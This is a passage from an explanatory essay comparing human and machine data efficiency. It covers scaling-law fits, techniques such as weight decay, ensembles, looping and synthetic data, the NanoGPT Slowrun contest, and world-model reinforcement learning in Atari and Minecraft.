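If k is 1, this is the Chinchilla law. In the main experiments, k was between 0.31 and 0.45, which means size and data interact, and the new form cut prediction errors by a factor of 1.5 to 3. The derivation of M still works because keeping the loss fixed means keeping the sum in brackets fixed, so only the fitted exponents change. The table applies the derivation to both forms, each fitted to two collections of training runs.

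| Training runs | Form | a | b | Data multiplier at unlimited size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer's | Chinchilla | 0.27 | 0.24 | 14 |
| Farseer's | Skaling | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 |
| Meta's | Chinchilla | 0.34 | 0.31 | 8.1 |
| Meta's | Skaling | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 |

The better-fitting form gives the smaller saving in both cases. Patel claims that different constants wouldn't change the nature of his result, and these fits support this. Their estimates differ by a factor of five, but none is close to 1,000.

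### Small changes in loss

These comparisons are between models with equal loss. A developer could instead train a larger model on the same data to lower the loss. If the original model was compute-optimal, increasing its size without limit would remove about half of the excess loss. Users care about a model's abilities rather than its loss, and abilities need not improve in proportion to the fall in loss. At some point, a model might become much better at learning from its prompt or from reinforcement learning, in which case size would improve marginal data efficiency by far more than a factor of 7.

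There is some evidence for this in reinforcement learning. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compared models of 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on mathematical reasoning, and the larger ones reached a lower test loss from the same data. The advantage began to level off after 32 billion parameters, and there was no sudden jump. The objection is a good reason not to read Patel's factor as a limit on what larger models can do. But it doesn't by itself show that they would learn new skills as people do, because that depends on where any threshold lies, which can't be inferred from the scaling law.

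### Whether anything changes the exponents

Greater size removes one term of the formula. A higher b would make the other term shrink faster, and the saving would grow without limit as data increases. Suppose a new method matches the corrected fit at 1 billion tokens but has a b of 0.5 instead of 0.366. It would need about 1.1 trillion tokens to match the data term that an ordinary model reaches at 15 trillion, a multiplier of 13. If the ordinary model had a hundred times as much data, the multiplier would be about 45.

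This is why researchers care more about exponents than constants. But a multiplier of 1,000 at 15 trillion tokens would require b to be about 1.3, three and a half times its present value. To account for how efficiently people learn from data, a better exponent would have to be much larger than today's or start helping at much smaller amounts of data.

Some theorists think b can't change much at all. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that broad features of language models fix the exponents, and that changes in architecture or data affect only the coefficients. One such feature is the softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) reports that in small artificial models, the loss falls with an exponent of one third whenever a softmax has to put nearly all its probability on a few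 options. Large language models show exponents close to that. (The original and corrected values of b lie on either side of it. If a were one third too, unlimited size would save a factor of exactly 8.)

*Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) reports a similar result for optimizers, the rules that turn errors into parameter changes. The choice of optimizer affected how much a model learned per step but not how much it could learn per sample. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compared three recipes for limited data and found fitted exponents of 0.23 to 0.24 for all of them, so the better recipes reduced the data needed by a constant factor.

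Other experiments have changed the exponents, mostly by matching the network to its task. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) cites networks that predict the forces between atoms, whose data exponent changes if the design guarantees that rotating a molecule rotates the forces with it. On artificial languages built from nested phrases, convolutional networks, whose structure mirrors the nesting, improve faster than the transformers used for language models. In these cases, the right prior knowledge gives a learner a head start and also changes how quickly it improves. It is unclear whether anyone can find an equally good match for ordinary language, because nobody can write down its rules so neatly.

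A striking recent result for language concerns compute. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) started training with a fairly shallow network, then deepened it partway through by copying its middle layers and training the copies separately. The idea is that networks learn simple patterns first and can't use great depth until later. They also rescaled the signal between blocks of layers and added back the output of the earliest layers, to keep the deeper layers from losing influence.

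A standard network needed 1.30 times as much compute as the growing one to reach the same loss at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and 1.55 times as much at 10²⁰. This widening advantage means the growing network had a better exponent. Rescaling and adding back the early output, without any growth, also improved the exponent, but by less. Chen and colleagues think others had missed such effects because they reused settings tuned for standard networks. When Chen and colleagues used those settings for the rescaled network, the improvement in its exponent disappeared.

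They then trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model with eight times the compute of the largest runs they had fitted, and its loss was slightly lower than predicted. They project an advantage of 2.7 times at 10²⁵ FLOP, which is still a long extrapolation.

This improves the exponent for compute, which is ab/(a + b) under the Chinchilla law, but the gain could come from a, b or both. If a 2.7-fold compute saving were split evenly between size and data, the data multiplier would be only about 1.6. The data saving is probably smaller than that, because the growing networks worked best with 7 to 8 tokens per parameter, against 5 for the standard design. The work shows that exponents are less fixed than most researchers had assumed, but it doesn't yet improve data efficiency much.

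### Gwern's proposal

Gwern suggests that large models save so little data because developers train them the wrong way. He proposes training models of several trillion parameters on small, varied and heavily filtered datasets, with a very high learning rate, so each example changes the parameters a lot.

Training is often compared to walking downhill in fog. Small steps lead into the nearest valley, which may be narrow, where the model does little more than memorise examples. Large steps throw the model out of narrow valleys, so it can settle only in a broad one, where its answers don't depend on exact parameter values. Gwern expects broad valleys to correspond to general rules. He calls the process catapulting and thinks the brain, which has a vast number of synapses and little data, does something like it. A model trained this way would perform badly until near the end of training and would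 remember few of its examples. He connects this poor memory with people's inability to remember early childhood.

If Gwern is right, the Chinchilla law does not show what larger models can do, because DeepMind fitted it to models trained in the ordinary way. The brain-size explanation would then be half right, since size would matter a great deal when combined with a different way of training. But Gwern rates the idea "unlikely", and the case for it is that it would explain many puzzles at once. He proposes training a model with a cyclical learning rate, in which the steps repeatedly grow and shrink, and then testing it on hard problems in arithmetic and image classification. This would be an expensive gamble because, by his account, a run that was going to succeed would look like a failure for most of its length, so a company could not easily tell when to stop paying for it.

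## Learning more from a fixed amount of text

Gwern's proposal is untested, but researchers have measured several less drastic ways to learn more from a small dataset. A developer who can't get more text can train on the same text repeatedly, train several models on it, or have a model write new text based on it. These methods use computation in place of data. The Chinchilla law assumes a single pass over the data, so it doesn't limit how much data they can save. The argument's third premise, that more computation reduces people's advantage only by a small factor, therefore depends on how well these methods work.

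### Repetition and overfitting

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that repetition works well at first. Up to about four passes were nearly as good as the same amount of fresh text, and after that the value of each pass declined. They expressed this as a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that the repeated text is worth:

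D′ = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the amount of unique data and R is the number of passes after the first. R* is a fitted constant that sets how quickly repetition loses its value. If R* is 15, which is close to the fitted value, four passes are worth 3.7 passes of fresh text and 16 passes are worth 10.5. No number of passes is worth more than 16 passes of fresh text.

In practice, too many extra passes do harm because the network overfits, although in this formula they can only become useless. Suppose the training text includes an article about a bakery that opened in 1987. On the first pass, the network learns mostly things that help with other articles too, such as that a year often follows the words "opened in". By the thirtieth pass, memorising the year may be almost all it has left to gain from this sentence, and it may then give 1987 too high a probability in articles about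 other bakeries. Its loss on the training text keeps falling while its loss on new text rises.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured the harm. They trained hundreds of models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters, making up to 16 passes over 50 million to 6 billion tokens. The simplest of their formulas adds a penalty to the Chinchilla law:

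penalty = P × R × N / U

P is a fitted constant and N is the number of parameters. Doubling the model's size or halving the amount of text doubles the penalty. In the most detailed formula, each further pass over the text also does more harm than the one before.

The formula leads to large models and few passes. For 500 million tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, it gives 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The Chinchilla law, which treats repeated text as new, gives 700 million parameters and ten passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, and the larger one did better, with a perplexity of 17.7 compared with 20.4.

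### Weight decay

Developers can reduce overfitting with weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A parameter stays large if many passages push it in the same direction, but one that serves only to memorise a single sentence shrinks until that sentence appears again and pushes it back.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford tested how far this can go with 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on computation. Patel assumes a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by age 18. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the number of passes for each. The best loss was about 3.75.

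They then tuned weight decay as well. The best setting rose with model size to 3.2, over 30 times the usual value, and larger models now did better than smaller ones at every size tried. The two smaller models did best with 16 passes and the two larger ones with 8. Results for the four sizes fitted the formula

L = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02

with N in billions of parameters. As N grows, the second term vanishes, so 3.43 is a fitted limit: the loss the formula predicts for an infinitely large model trained on the same 200 million tokens. By the same formula, the largest model they trained is already at about 3.47.

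A formula with three adjustable constants will usually fit four measurements well, so the good fit is weak evidence for the limit. Repeating the procedure with three random seeds moved the limit by at most 0.02, which would change the data multiplier by about 6 percent. But this measures only random variation between runs, and doesn't show whether much larger models would follow the same curve.

Lovelace and colleagues found support for the main finding using up to 30 times as much text. In their experiments, a weight decay of 1.0 cut the overfitting penalty by about 70 percent.

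### Ensembles

An ensemble uses more computation without making any one network larger. Kim and colleagues trained several models on the same text, varying only their random starting parameters and the order of the text, and averaged their predictions. Together, three 300-million-parameter models beat the limit of 3.43 for a single model of any size.

One reason is that separately trained networks memorise different chance patterns in the text, so their errors partly cancel out. Another, from a theory cited in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, is that text often contains several clues that would each be enough to predict a word. A single network tends to rely on one of them, while the members of an ensemble rely on different ones. This may also explain why large ensembles worked best when their members were individually somewhat overfitted, with twice as many training passes and half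 as much weight decay as a model trained to work alone.

With these settings, the fitted limit on the loss is 3.27 for an unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models, and 3.17 if the models can also grow without limit. Kim and colleagues converted these results to data multipliers by estimating how much text the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss.

| Recipe for 200 million tokens | Data multiplier | Basis |
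|---|---|---|
| Usual weight decay, best model size | 1 | Trained |
| One model of 1.4 billion parameters, strong weight decay | 2.09 | Trained |
| One model of unlimited size | 2.29 | Fitted limit |
| Five models of 1.4 billion parameters | 3.75 | Trained |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 5.17 | Fitted limit |

The 5.17 figure is less certain than the 2.29 figure because it comes from fitting a curve to four values that are themselves fitted limits. The 3.75 figure does not require extrapolating model size or the number of models, and it already accounts for most of the gain. The advantage was similar at 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, which is expected if the recipes share the same exponent.

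Running an ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute as running one, so Kim and colleagues distilled an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models into a single 300-million-parameter student. They had the ensemble generate text without a prompt, then trained the student on a mixture of this text and the original. The student's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model of that size. It therefore kept 83 percent of the ensemble's advantage with an eighth of the parameters.

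### The result for mathematics

The largest multiplier in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, 17.5, comes from taking a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that Meta had already trained and training it further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Eight such models used together averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests. A single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens with the settings of an earlier study averaged 39.2 percent.

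| Training on mathematical text | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 24.3 |
| 4 billion tokens, original settings | 30.6 |
| Smaller batches | 34.5 |
| Smaller batches and repeated passes | 35.8 |
| The same, with an ensemble of eight | 40.6 |
| 73 billion tokens, original settings | 39.2 |

Using smaller batches, which means adjusting the parameters after fewer tokens, gave almost 4 of the 10 points gained over the original settings. The model trained on 73 billion tokens didn't have this advantage, so part of the 17.5 figure comes from comparing tuned settings with untuned ones. Strong weight decay, which is very important when training from scratch, did not help here.

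The result is still encouraging for developers because it concerns marginal data efficiency. Good mathematical text is scarcer than web text, and a company adding one skill to a trained model can more easily afford eight short training runs than eight full pretraining runs.

### NanoGPT Slowrun

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) turned the same problem into a public contest. Entrants train on 100 million tokens of web text, and the lowest loss on new text wins. Some tracks have time limits, and one has almost no limit on computation.

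In March, less than a month after the start, Q Labs announced a data multiplier of 10. An ensemble of ten models, each with 1.8 billion parameters, had matched an ordinary model trained on ten times as much text, a billion tokens. The entry also used strong weight decay and looping, in which each token goes through some of the network's layers several times, adding computation but no parameters. Each model after the first learned partly from the predictions of the one trained before it.

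Training took about 44 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. According to Q Labs, that is nearly 9,000 times as much computation as an ordinary single pass over the same text.

Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, raised the multiplier to 12.9 in June. They varied the learning rate in cycles and saved a copy of the network each time it settled in a new valley, which gave them 480 copies from five training runs. Each copy learned partly from its predecessor's predictions, and they used a small amount of held-out text to set each copy's weight in the final average. With this method, they needed only 56 passes to match what an ordinary ensemble achieved with 256. Gwern also suggests a cyclical learning rate, but to find one broad valley rather than to collect many different networks.

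Slowrun's multipliers of 10 and 12.9 are not directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' 5.17, because the baselines are different. Kim and colleagues compare their methods with a model that already repeats its text, with the number of passes and the model size tuned. Slowrun's multipliers are relative to Nanochat, an ordinary small language model trained without repetition. The table places several results on Mandal and colleagues' published reference curve, which shows Nanochat's loss at each amount of text.

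| Training on 100 million tokens | Loss | Data multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Nanochat, one pass | 4.73 | 1 |
| Mandal and colleagues' network, one pass | 3.80 | 2.3 |
| The same network, four passes | 3.37 | 4.0 |
| Best entry limited to one hour, April | 3.20 | 6.1 |
| Ensemble of ten models, March | 3.05 | 10 |
| 256 passes in total, June | 3.00 | 12.0 |
| 960 passes in total, June | 2.99 | 12.9 |

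With a better network and better training settings, a model that sees each text only once does as well as Nanochat would with more than twice as much text. Making four passes over the text raises this multiplier to 4. The later changes, including hundreds of extra passes and the ensembles, raise it by a further factor of about 3.2. This is close to the 3.75 that Kim and colleagues measured for five models, so the two projects' results differ less than their headline numbers do.

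Besides the improvement in loss, Mandal and colleagues estimate an average multiplier of 16 on three tests of science questions and physical common sense. This estimate is rough because Nanochat's average score barely changes between 1 billion and 1.2 billion tokens, so a small difference in score can look like a large difference in data.

### Whether the gains hold at larger scale

Slowrun uses 100 million tokens of text, less than a hundred-thousandth of what developers use to train a leading model. Q Labs chose this amount so that people could afford to try radical ideas. It says it is still unknown whether the winning methods work with more text.

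Scaling laws for repeated text could help to answer it, but the first ones oddly implied that too much compute makes results worse. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* that under Lovelace and colleagues' law, the best loss on 100 million tokens rises once training compute passes about 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. This is partly because Lovelace and colleagues used the same weight decay for every model size and number of passes within each set of experiments, so their largest runs overfitted more than necessary. Their law also leaves out ensembles, which can use extra compute without more overfitting.

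Baron and colleagues searched for the best settings in 110 combinations of model size, text and passes. The best weight decay was proportional to

N^0.40 × R^0.66 / U^0.87

where R now counts all the passes. Doubling the passes calls for about 1.6 times as much weight decay, and doubling the unique text calls for a little over half as much. With settings chosen this way and ensembles allowed, the loss on 100 million tokens fell to 3.27 at 10¹⁹ FLOP and below 3.20 at 10²⁰. The older recipe never got below 3.35.

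When Baron and colleagues used their formula to choose settings for single models instead of ensembles, the loss eventually rose again. Kim and colleagues' estimated limit of 3.43 for a single model assumes that the loss keeps falling, so this result casts some doubt on their estimate. The doubt is limited because Kim and colleagues searched for the best settings at each size, while Baron and colleagues extrapolated theirs.

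On present evidence, ensembles also suit only developers with thousands of times more computation than their text would normally call for. By Baron and colleagues' rule of thumb, adding a second model becomes worthwhile once training compute exceeds about 14,000 × U^1.9 FLOP, where U is the number of tokens in the text. For 100 million tokens that is 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 7,000 times what a compute-optimal model needs for one pass over the text. For 10 trillion tokens it is about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 2,300 times the single pass. Baron and colleagues fitted the rule to between 25 million and 400 million tokens, so the figures for 10 trillion could be badly wrong.

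The best number of passes over the data also depends on its price. Bryant and Liu propose a scaling law with separate terms for too small a model, too little training and overfitting, and use it to divide a fixed budget between data and computation. In their example, a developer paying web-text prices should make about three passes. If data costs a hundred times as much relative to computation, as licensed text might, the best number is 80. At expert-written prices, ten times higher again, it is 1,250. They chose the overfitting constants as an illustration, so the exact numbers mean little. But the general pattern, more passes when data is more expensive, is plausible and would explain why companies with plenty of web text have had little reason to train like Slowrun's entrants.

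Bryant and Liu's law also implies that for a fixed amount of text there is a best model size, and that larger models do worse even with unlimited computation. Kim and colleagues' larger models always did better, but this need not contradict the law. Its constants describe one training recipe at a time, and strengthening weight decay as models grow changes the recipe.

Looping has been tested on hundreds of billions of tokens. *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* (2026) compares two networks of about 700 million parameters, one of which goes through its layers twice. The looped network needed 233 billion tokens to match the other's loss after 400 billion, a multiplier of 1.7. The multiplier ranged from 1.4 to 2.1 across different kinds of text. The looped network used twice as much computation per token but needed fewer tokens, so reaching the same loss took only about 16 percent more computation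 in total. Looping therefore saves far more data for each unit of extra computation than an ensemble does, though additional loops can't keep giving the same saving indefinitely.

### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model learns to restore tokens hidden at random in a passage, using the words on both sides, rather than to predict the next token. Training hides different tokens on each pass through the text, so the model faces a slightly different problem each time and gains less from memorising what comes next.

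*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) found that diffusion models do better than autoregressive ones when text is scarce and has to be repeated. But both kinds of model were trained with the usual weight decay of 0.1, which Kim and colleagues soon afterwards found to be far too low for autoregressive models in this situation.

In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), Xu, Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with strong weight decay. These are their results for models of 257 million parameters trained on 100 million tokens.

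| | Ordinary model, loss | Diffusion model, loss |
|---|---|---|
| Usual weight decay | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong weight decay | 3.42 | 3.48 |

The diffusion model's advantage disappeared, so most of the earlier difference came from too little weight decay. The comparison doesn't show that diffusion models are worse, because the figure for a diffusion model is only an upper bound on its true loss, and Xu and colleagues used the ordinary model's weight decay for the diffusion model instead of tuning it separately.

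Hiding tokens still helps a little. Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models to predict the next token on each passage twice, once with the passage intact and once with some of the input tokens hidden. Even with strong weight decay, this lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate a multiplier of about 1.3 at 200 million to 400 million tokens. The gains were largest where a common word followed strange text, such as a rare name or a broken piece of web code, which is where a network that has memorised odd contexts would do badly.

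GPT-BERT, the 2024 BabyLM winner, also combines the two kinds of training, and most of its training is on predicting hidden tokens. This may partly explain why it still did well after more than 200 passes over its text.

### Text that a model writes from its own training data

Text written by a model that has seen only the original corpus contains no new facts, so it seems impossible for another model trained on that corpus to learn anything from it. If each model trains only on text generated by the previous one, performance can collapse over several generations. Mixing the generated text with the original avoids this.

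In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, a 300-million-parameter model generated text, and a new model of the same size and design was trained on a mixture of this text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model did much better than the first and matched the fitted loss limit of 3.43 for a single model of any size. Under the paper's data scaling law, this corresponds to a multiplier of about 2.3, compared with about 1.6 for the best ordinary model of that size.

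One explanation is that the student acts like a small ensemble. Its starting parameters are random and different from the teacher's, so it would tend to pick up different clues from the original text, and it also learns the teacher's clues from the generated text. The method needs no large model at any stage, so it is one of the less compute-intensive ways to save data.

In 2025, researchers at Stanford and Apple proposed a more elaborate version called synthetic bootstrapped pretraining. They find pairs of related documents in the corpus, such as two articles on the same subject, and train a model to write the second document of each pair when given the first. They then use the model to write many new documents. Ordinary pretraining mostly treats documents as unrelated, so the model may learn something from the pairs that it wouldn't learn from repetition. In their experiments, adding the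 new documents worked better than repeating the old ones, though a model with access to much more real text did better still.

### Training on artificial patterns first

A developer can also train a network on patterns that contain no language before training it on real text. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) generated such patterns with neural cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells with a rule that updates every cell at each step, based on the cell's own state and the states of its neighbours. In a neural cellular automaton, the rule is a small neural network. Different networks give different rules, so a computer can generate as many patterns as needed with very little computation.

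The researchers turned the changing grids into sequences of tokens and trained a language model to predict them. To predict them well, the model has to work out the rule from the earlier part of the sequence, much as it later has to work out the subject of a page from its text. The model then learned ordinary text faster than one that started from random parameters.

The patterns contain no vocabulary, grammar or facts, so any reduction in the text needed must come from more general skills, such as following regularities over a long stretch of tokens. This roughly parallels the idea that evolution gave people a better way of learning instead of knowledge. If brief training on artificial patterns can supply some of these skills, then a network's random starting point explains part of its poor data efficiency. But a network that learns faster at first may keep only a small advantage by the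 end of a long training run, and testing this would require experiments with several amounts of text.

### Which gains multiply

The gains from model size and ensembling multiply, at least judging by the fitted limits. Unlimited size gives a multiplier of 2.29, and adding an unlimited ensemble raises it by a further factor of nearly 2.3, to 5.17. The 5.17 already includes unlimited size, so it can't also be multiplied by the factor of 7 that the Chinchilla law gives for unlimited model size.

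Learning from a predecessor's predictions adds little to a large ensemble. When Mandal and colleagues removed this step from their 256-pass recipe, the loss rose from 3.003 to 3.028, and the multiplier on their reference curve fell from 12.0 to 10.8. The step improves each copy but also makes the copies more alike, so averaging them helps less.

Diffusion and strong weight decay overlap almost completely, since both work mainly by preventing memorisation. Only the factor of 1.3 for hidden tokens remains.

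Looping may also overlap with the rest. In Slowrun's one-hour track, one entry introduced looping and another extended it. Together they lowered the loss from 3.295 to 3.278, equivalent to having about 4 percent more data, compared with the 70 percent in *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer*. The two results are hard to compare because the Slowrun entries looped only a few layers, and only during the last three passes.

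Baron and colleagues suggest extending their law to artificial patterns and to networks that grow during training, which would show how much these add to ensembles and weight decay. The most generous estimate would multiply Slowrun's factor of 12.9 by 1.7 for looping and 1.3 for hidden tokens, which gives about 29. This counts looping twice, because Slowrun's record already uses it. It also includes the factor of 2.3 that comes from a better network and settings than Nanochat's. By comparison, Patel's ratio of the text leading models use to the text people use is at least 100,000.

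## Whether a different learning method is missing

Even when models learn more from a fixed amount of text, they still use far more text than people do. Because people learn from so much less, Gu concludes that there must be a more data-efficient algorithm, objective or architecture, or some combination of these. People are good evidence that more data-efficient learning is possible, but we can't tell from their example which part current systems lack or how much computation a machine version would take.

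Model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a world model and practises inside it, has the most experimental support of the candidates. Knoche otherwise doubts that much is missing, but thinks the brain probably does something like this and notes that chatbot training includes nothing similar.

### Practising inside a world model

Suppose a program is learning Breakout, the Atari game in which a paddle bounces a ball into a wall of bricks. It plays for a few minutes and stores every screen, action and point scored. A network called the world model then learns to predict, from a screen and an action, the next screen and whether points will follow.

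The program next takes a stored screen and tries out actions inside the model. If the model predicts a miss after moving left and a point after moving right, the program becomes more likely to move right. Then it plays the real game again, a little better than before, and adds the new screens to its store. It also reuses the old screens, because it can learn more from them with a better world model.

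This saves data in two ways. First, imagined practice uses computation but no real play. Second, the world model learns from every screen, including the many on which nobody scores. A pass-or-fail mark carries at most one bit of information, whereas a prediction of the next screen can be wrong in thousands of places, and the network can learn from each error. But the model's errors can accumulate. A model that is slightly wrong about one step may be badly wrong after fifteen, and the program can then become good at the model's inaccurate version of the game instead of the real one.

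A reader of Knoche's post points out that developers training chatbots to write code have little need for a world model, because running the real program is cheaper and more accurate. World models should therefore help most where real attempts are slow, expensive or dangerous, as in robotics.

### Two hours of Atari

The standard test of data efficiency in games, Atari 100k, allows a program 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games, or about two hours of play per game. Scores are usually scaled so that random play is 0 and the human level is 1. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 2.43 for its program.

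EfficientZero V2 turns each screen into a compact summary and predicts how each action would change the summary. Before a move, it samples several actions and uses this learned model to simulate what would follow each one. It repeatedly drops the weaker half and uses its remaining simulations on the rest. The part of the network that proposes actions then learns to propose what the search chose. The program runs the same search on old recordings, so it can learn better moves from early games it played badly. Early in training, and for its newest recordings, it relies more on the points it actually scored, because the model's errors do the most harm in those cases.

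| Program | Plans or practises in a world model | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Yes | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| DreamerV3 | Yes | 1.12 | 0.49 |
| EfficientZero | Yes | 1.95 | 1.09 |
| BBF | No | 2.25 | 0.92 |
| EfficientZero V2 | Yes | 2.43 | 1.29 |

A world model is not enough by itself, since MuZero has one and scores poorly. EfficientZero descends from MuZero but also trains its model to predict its own next summary, and Wang and colleagues credit this extra training for its success. Planning in a world model is also not necessary for a high average. BBF comes close by using a larger network and reusing each recorded step more often, although its median is below the human level.

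EfficientZero V2 beat the human score on only 15 of the 26 games. A few very high scores raise its average considerably, such as 400 points in Breakout against a human score of 30. Without its five best games, the average falls to about 1.1. It fell far short of the human score in other games, with 100 points against about 69,600 in Private Eye, 1,974 against 42,055 in Seaquest, and zero in Freeway.

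According to Knoche, the wins are mostly fast arcade games that award points constantly, while the losses include games in which points are rare and depend on much earlier actions, such as Private Eye and Frostbite, and games that require a systematic search of a maze, such as Alien and Ms. Pac-Man. On nine of the games, no program in the comparison beat the human score.

A world model can hardly help with this kind of game at first. If the program has never scored, its model hasn't learned to predict points anywhere, so imagined practice doesn't show it how to score. A person who sees a chicken beside a road tries to get it across, even before scoring any points. Prior knowledge therefore seems to explain these losses better than a missing learning rule does, and an inborn reward for curiosity might help too.

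The 15 wins are impressive because the program started from random parameters and had only those two hours of experience, while the human players had been looking at moving objects since birth. At least in fast games with frequent points, a known deep-learning method already needs less total data than a person.

### Minecraft from recordings

Minecraft is a harder test because getting a diamond requires a player to gather wood, make a series of tools and dig deep underground. An experienced person needs about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced DreamerV3, the first program to find diamonds from scratch without human examples. Every trained copy found diamonds within 100 million steps, which is about 1,400 hours of play at 20 steps a second. Larger versions needed less data.

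Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned without playing the real game. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of recordings of paid players. In the first phase, a network learned to predict the video from earlier frames and the players' key presses and mouse movements. In the second, it learned which actions the players took in each of 20 tasks and how to recognise success at each one. In the third, it practised inside its own simulator, starting from recorded scenes and scoring its attempts by what it had learned about success.

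The researchers then put it into 1,000 new Minecraft worlds for an hour each. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90 percent of them and an iron pickaxe in 29 percent, and it found a diamond in 0.7 percent. It was the first program to find a diamond after learning only from recordings, but it is a much worse player than the people it learned from.

Hafner and colleagues stress that Dreamer 4 did far better than OpenAI's earlier VPT, which had trained on 270,000 hours of YouTube videos, about 100 times as much data as Dreamer 4 used. That factor of 100 overstates the world model's contribution, because a simple imitator trained only on the paid players' recordings also beat VPT. A better comparison is Dreamer 4 before and after its imagined practice. The practice raised its success rates and made it faster, with larger gains for items that were harder to get.

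Another of their results may matter more for data efficiency. When they removed the record of keys and mouse movements from all but 100 hours of the video, the simulator still predicted the effects of actions nearly as well, reaching 85 percent of the full model's gain on one measure of picture accuracy and 100 percent on another. It also did fairly well in two other regions of the game for which it had video but no record of actions. The web holds an enormous amount of video but almost no record of the actions that produced it, so a system that can learn mostly by watching, with a little acting, would have much more to learn from.

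Training such a simulator takes a lot of compute. Dreamer 4 has only 2 billion parameters, but training it took between 256 and 1,024 of Google's AI chips. Its memory covers just 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes change by themselves.

It also had help with planning. During the test, the researchers prompted it with one intermediate task after another, so it didn't have to work out that a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. People think in large steps like these without being told to. A reader of Knoche's post calls this ability temporal abstraction and considers it crucial to how people learn from so little. Most world models predict one small action at a time. If model-based learning is missing something, temporal abstraction seems a good candidate.

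### Whether imagined games count as experience

Byrnes agrees that the brain does model-based reinforcement learning, but he doesn't accept these programs as evidence that machines are catching up with people. His example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, which trained on 40 million games against itself. Byrnes would find it interesting if AlphaZero needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could have simulated the other 39,999,900. But he would still want to know why it needed 40 million games in total, since no person plays that many, even counting imagined games.

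Imagined practice also takes people time. Someone replaying yesterday's argument is mostly not listening to what is happening now, so the replay takes the place of new experience instead of adding to it. Byrnes concludes that replay and repeated passes are useful to a company that is short of data, but somewhat off-topic for comparing brains with machines.

If the brain practises unconsciously at the speed of the replay seen in rats, it gets far less practice than in Byrnes's example, where imagined games outnumber real ones by 400,000 to 1. When a rat rests after running through a maze, cells in its hippocampus fire again in the order of the run, up to about 20 times as fast. If a person's brain did this without a break for eight hours every night, it would add 160 hours of replay to 16 hours of waking life, a factor of 10. Real replay comes in short bursts, so the true factor must be much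 smaller. The same reader suggests that unconscious simulation could be orders of magnitude faster than this, but Byrnes finds that implausible.

Byrnes is right that the comparison with brains shows a real difference. People must learn more from each experience, real or imagined, than these programs do, and world models don't explain why. But his objection doesn't support the argument's third premise, that more computation with present methods can't reduce the difference by much. If a company can turn 100 real games into 40 million imagined ones, then computation does replace data, whether or not the brain works that way.

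How far this extends beyond games is uncertain, and driving is a discouraging case. According to Knoche, Waymo and Tesla already train their software inside learned world models, and Waymo's builds on Google's Genie 3. Yet both still rely on vast amounts of driving data. Byrnes argues that if a general learning program with years of varied experience could learn to drive as quickly as a teenager, somebody would already have built one, because that would be far easier than Waymo's and Tesla's approach.

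Knoche doubts that it would be easy even with the right algorithm. He gives a 60 percent chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. It would need over 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's car computer. Two years of continuous driving is 17,500 hours, nearly 900 times a teenager's 20 hours of practice but less than a fifth of the teenager's waking life before the first lesson. If the program could learn this way, it would be more data-efficient than a person, counting that earlier waking life as data, but nobody has built it.

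### One gaming card or a data centre

Byrnes and Knoche disagree most about how much computation is needed. Byrnes guesses that one consumer gaming card could both train human-level AI and run it. A good gaming card does roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 3 × 10²¹ in a year. Training an ordinary language model of 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take that card about 1,900 years. So the method Byrnes has in mind would have to use far less computation than today's methods, as well as being more data-efficient.

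Knoche answers that known gains in data efficiency mostly require more computation. World models have to be trained and then run many times for each real step. Generated text has to be produced before anyone can train on it, and the ten-model ensemble in the NanoGPT Slowrun contest used nearly 9,000 times the computation of a single pass. He expects this pattern to strengthen as researchers use up the easy improvements, and he estimates that training human-level AI will take at least 1,000 times the computation that the best gaming card can supply.

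He acknowledges exceptions. In the experiment with cellular automata, a model that first trained on 160 million tokens of artificial patterns then learned ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. It did better than a model that had first trained on ten times as many tokens of web text, so the method saved both data and computation.

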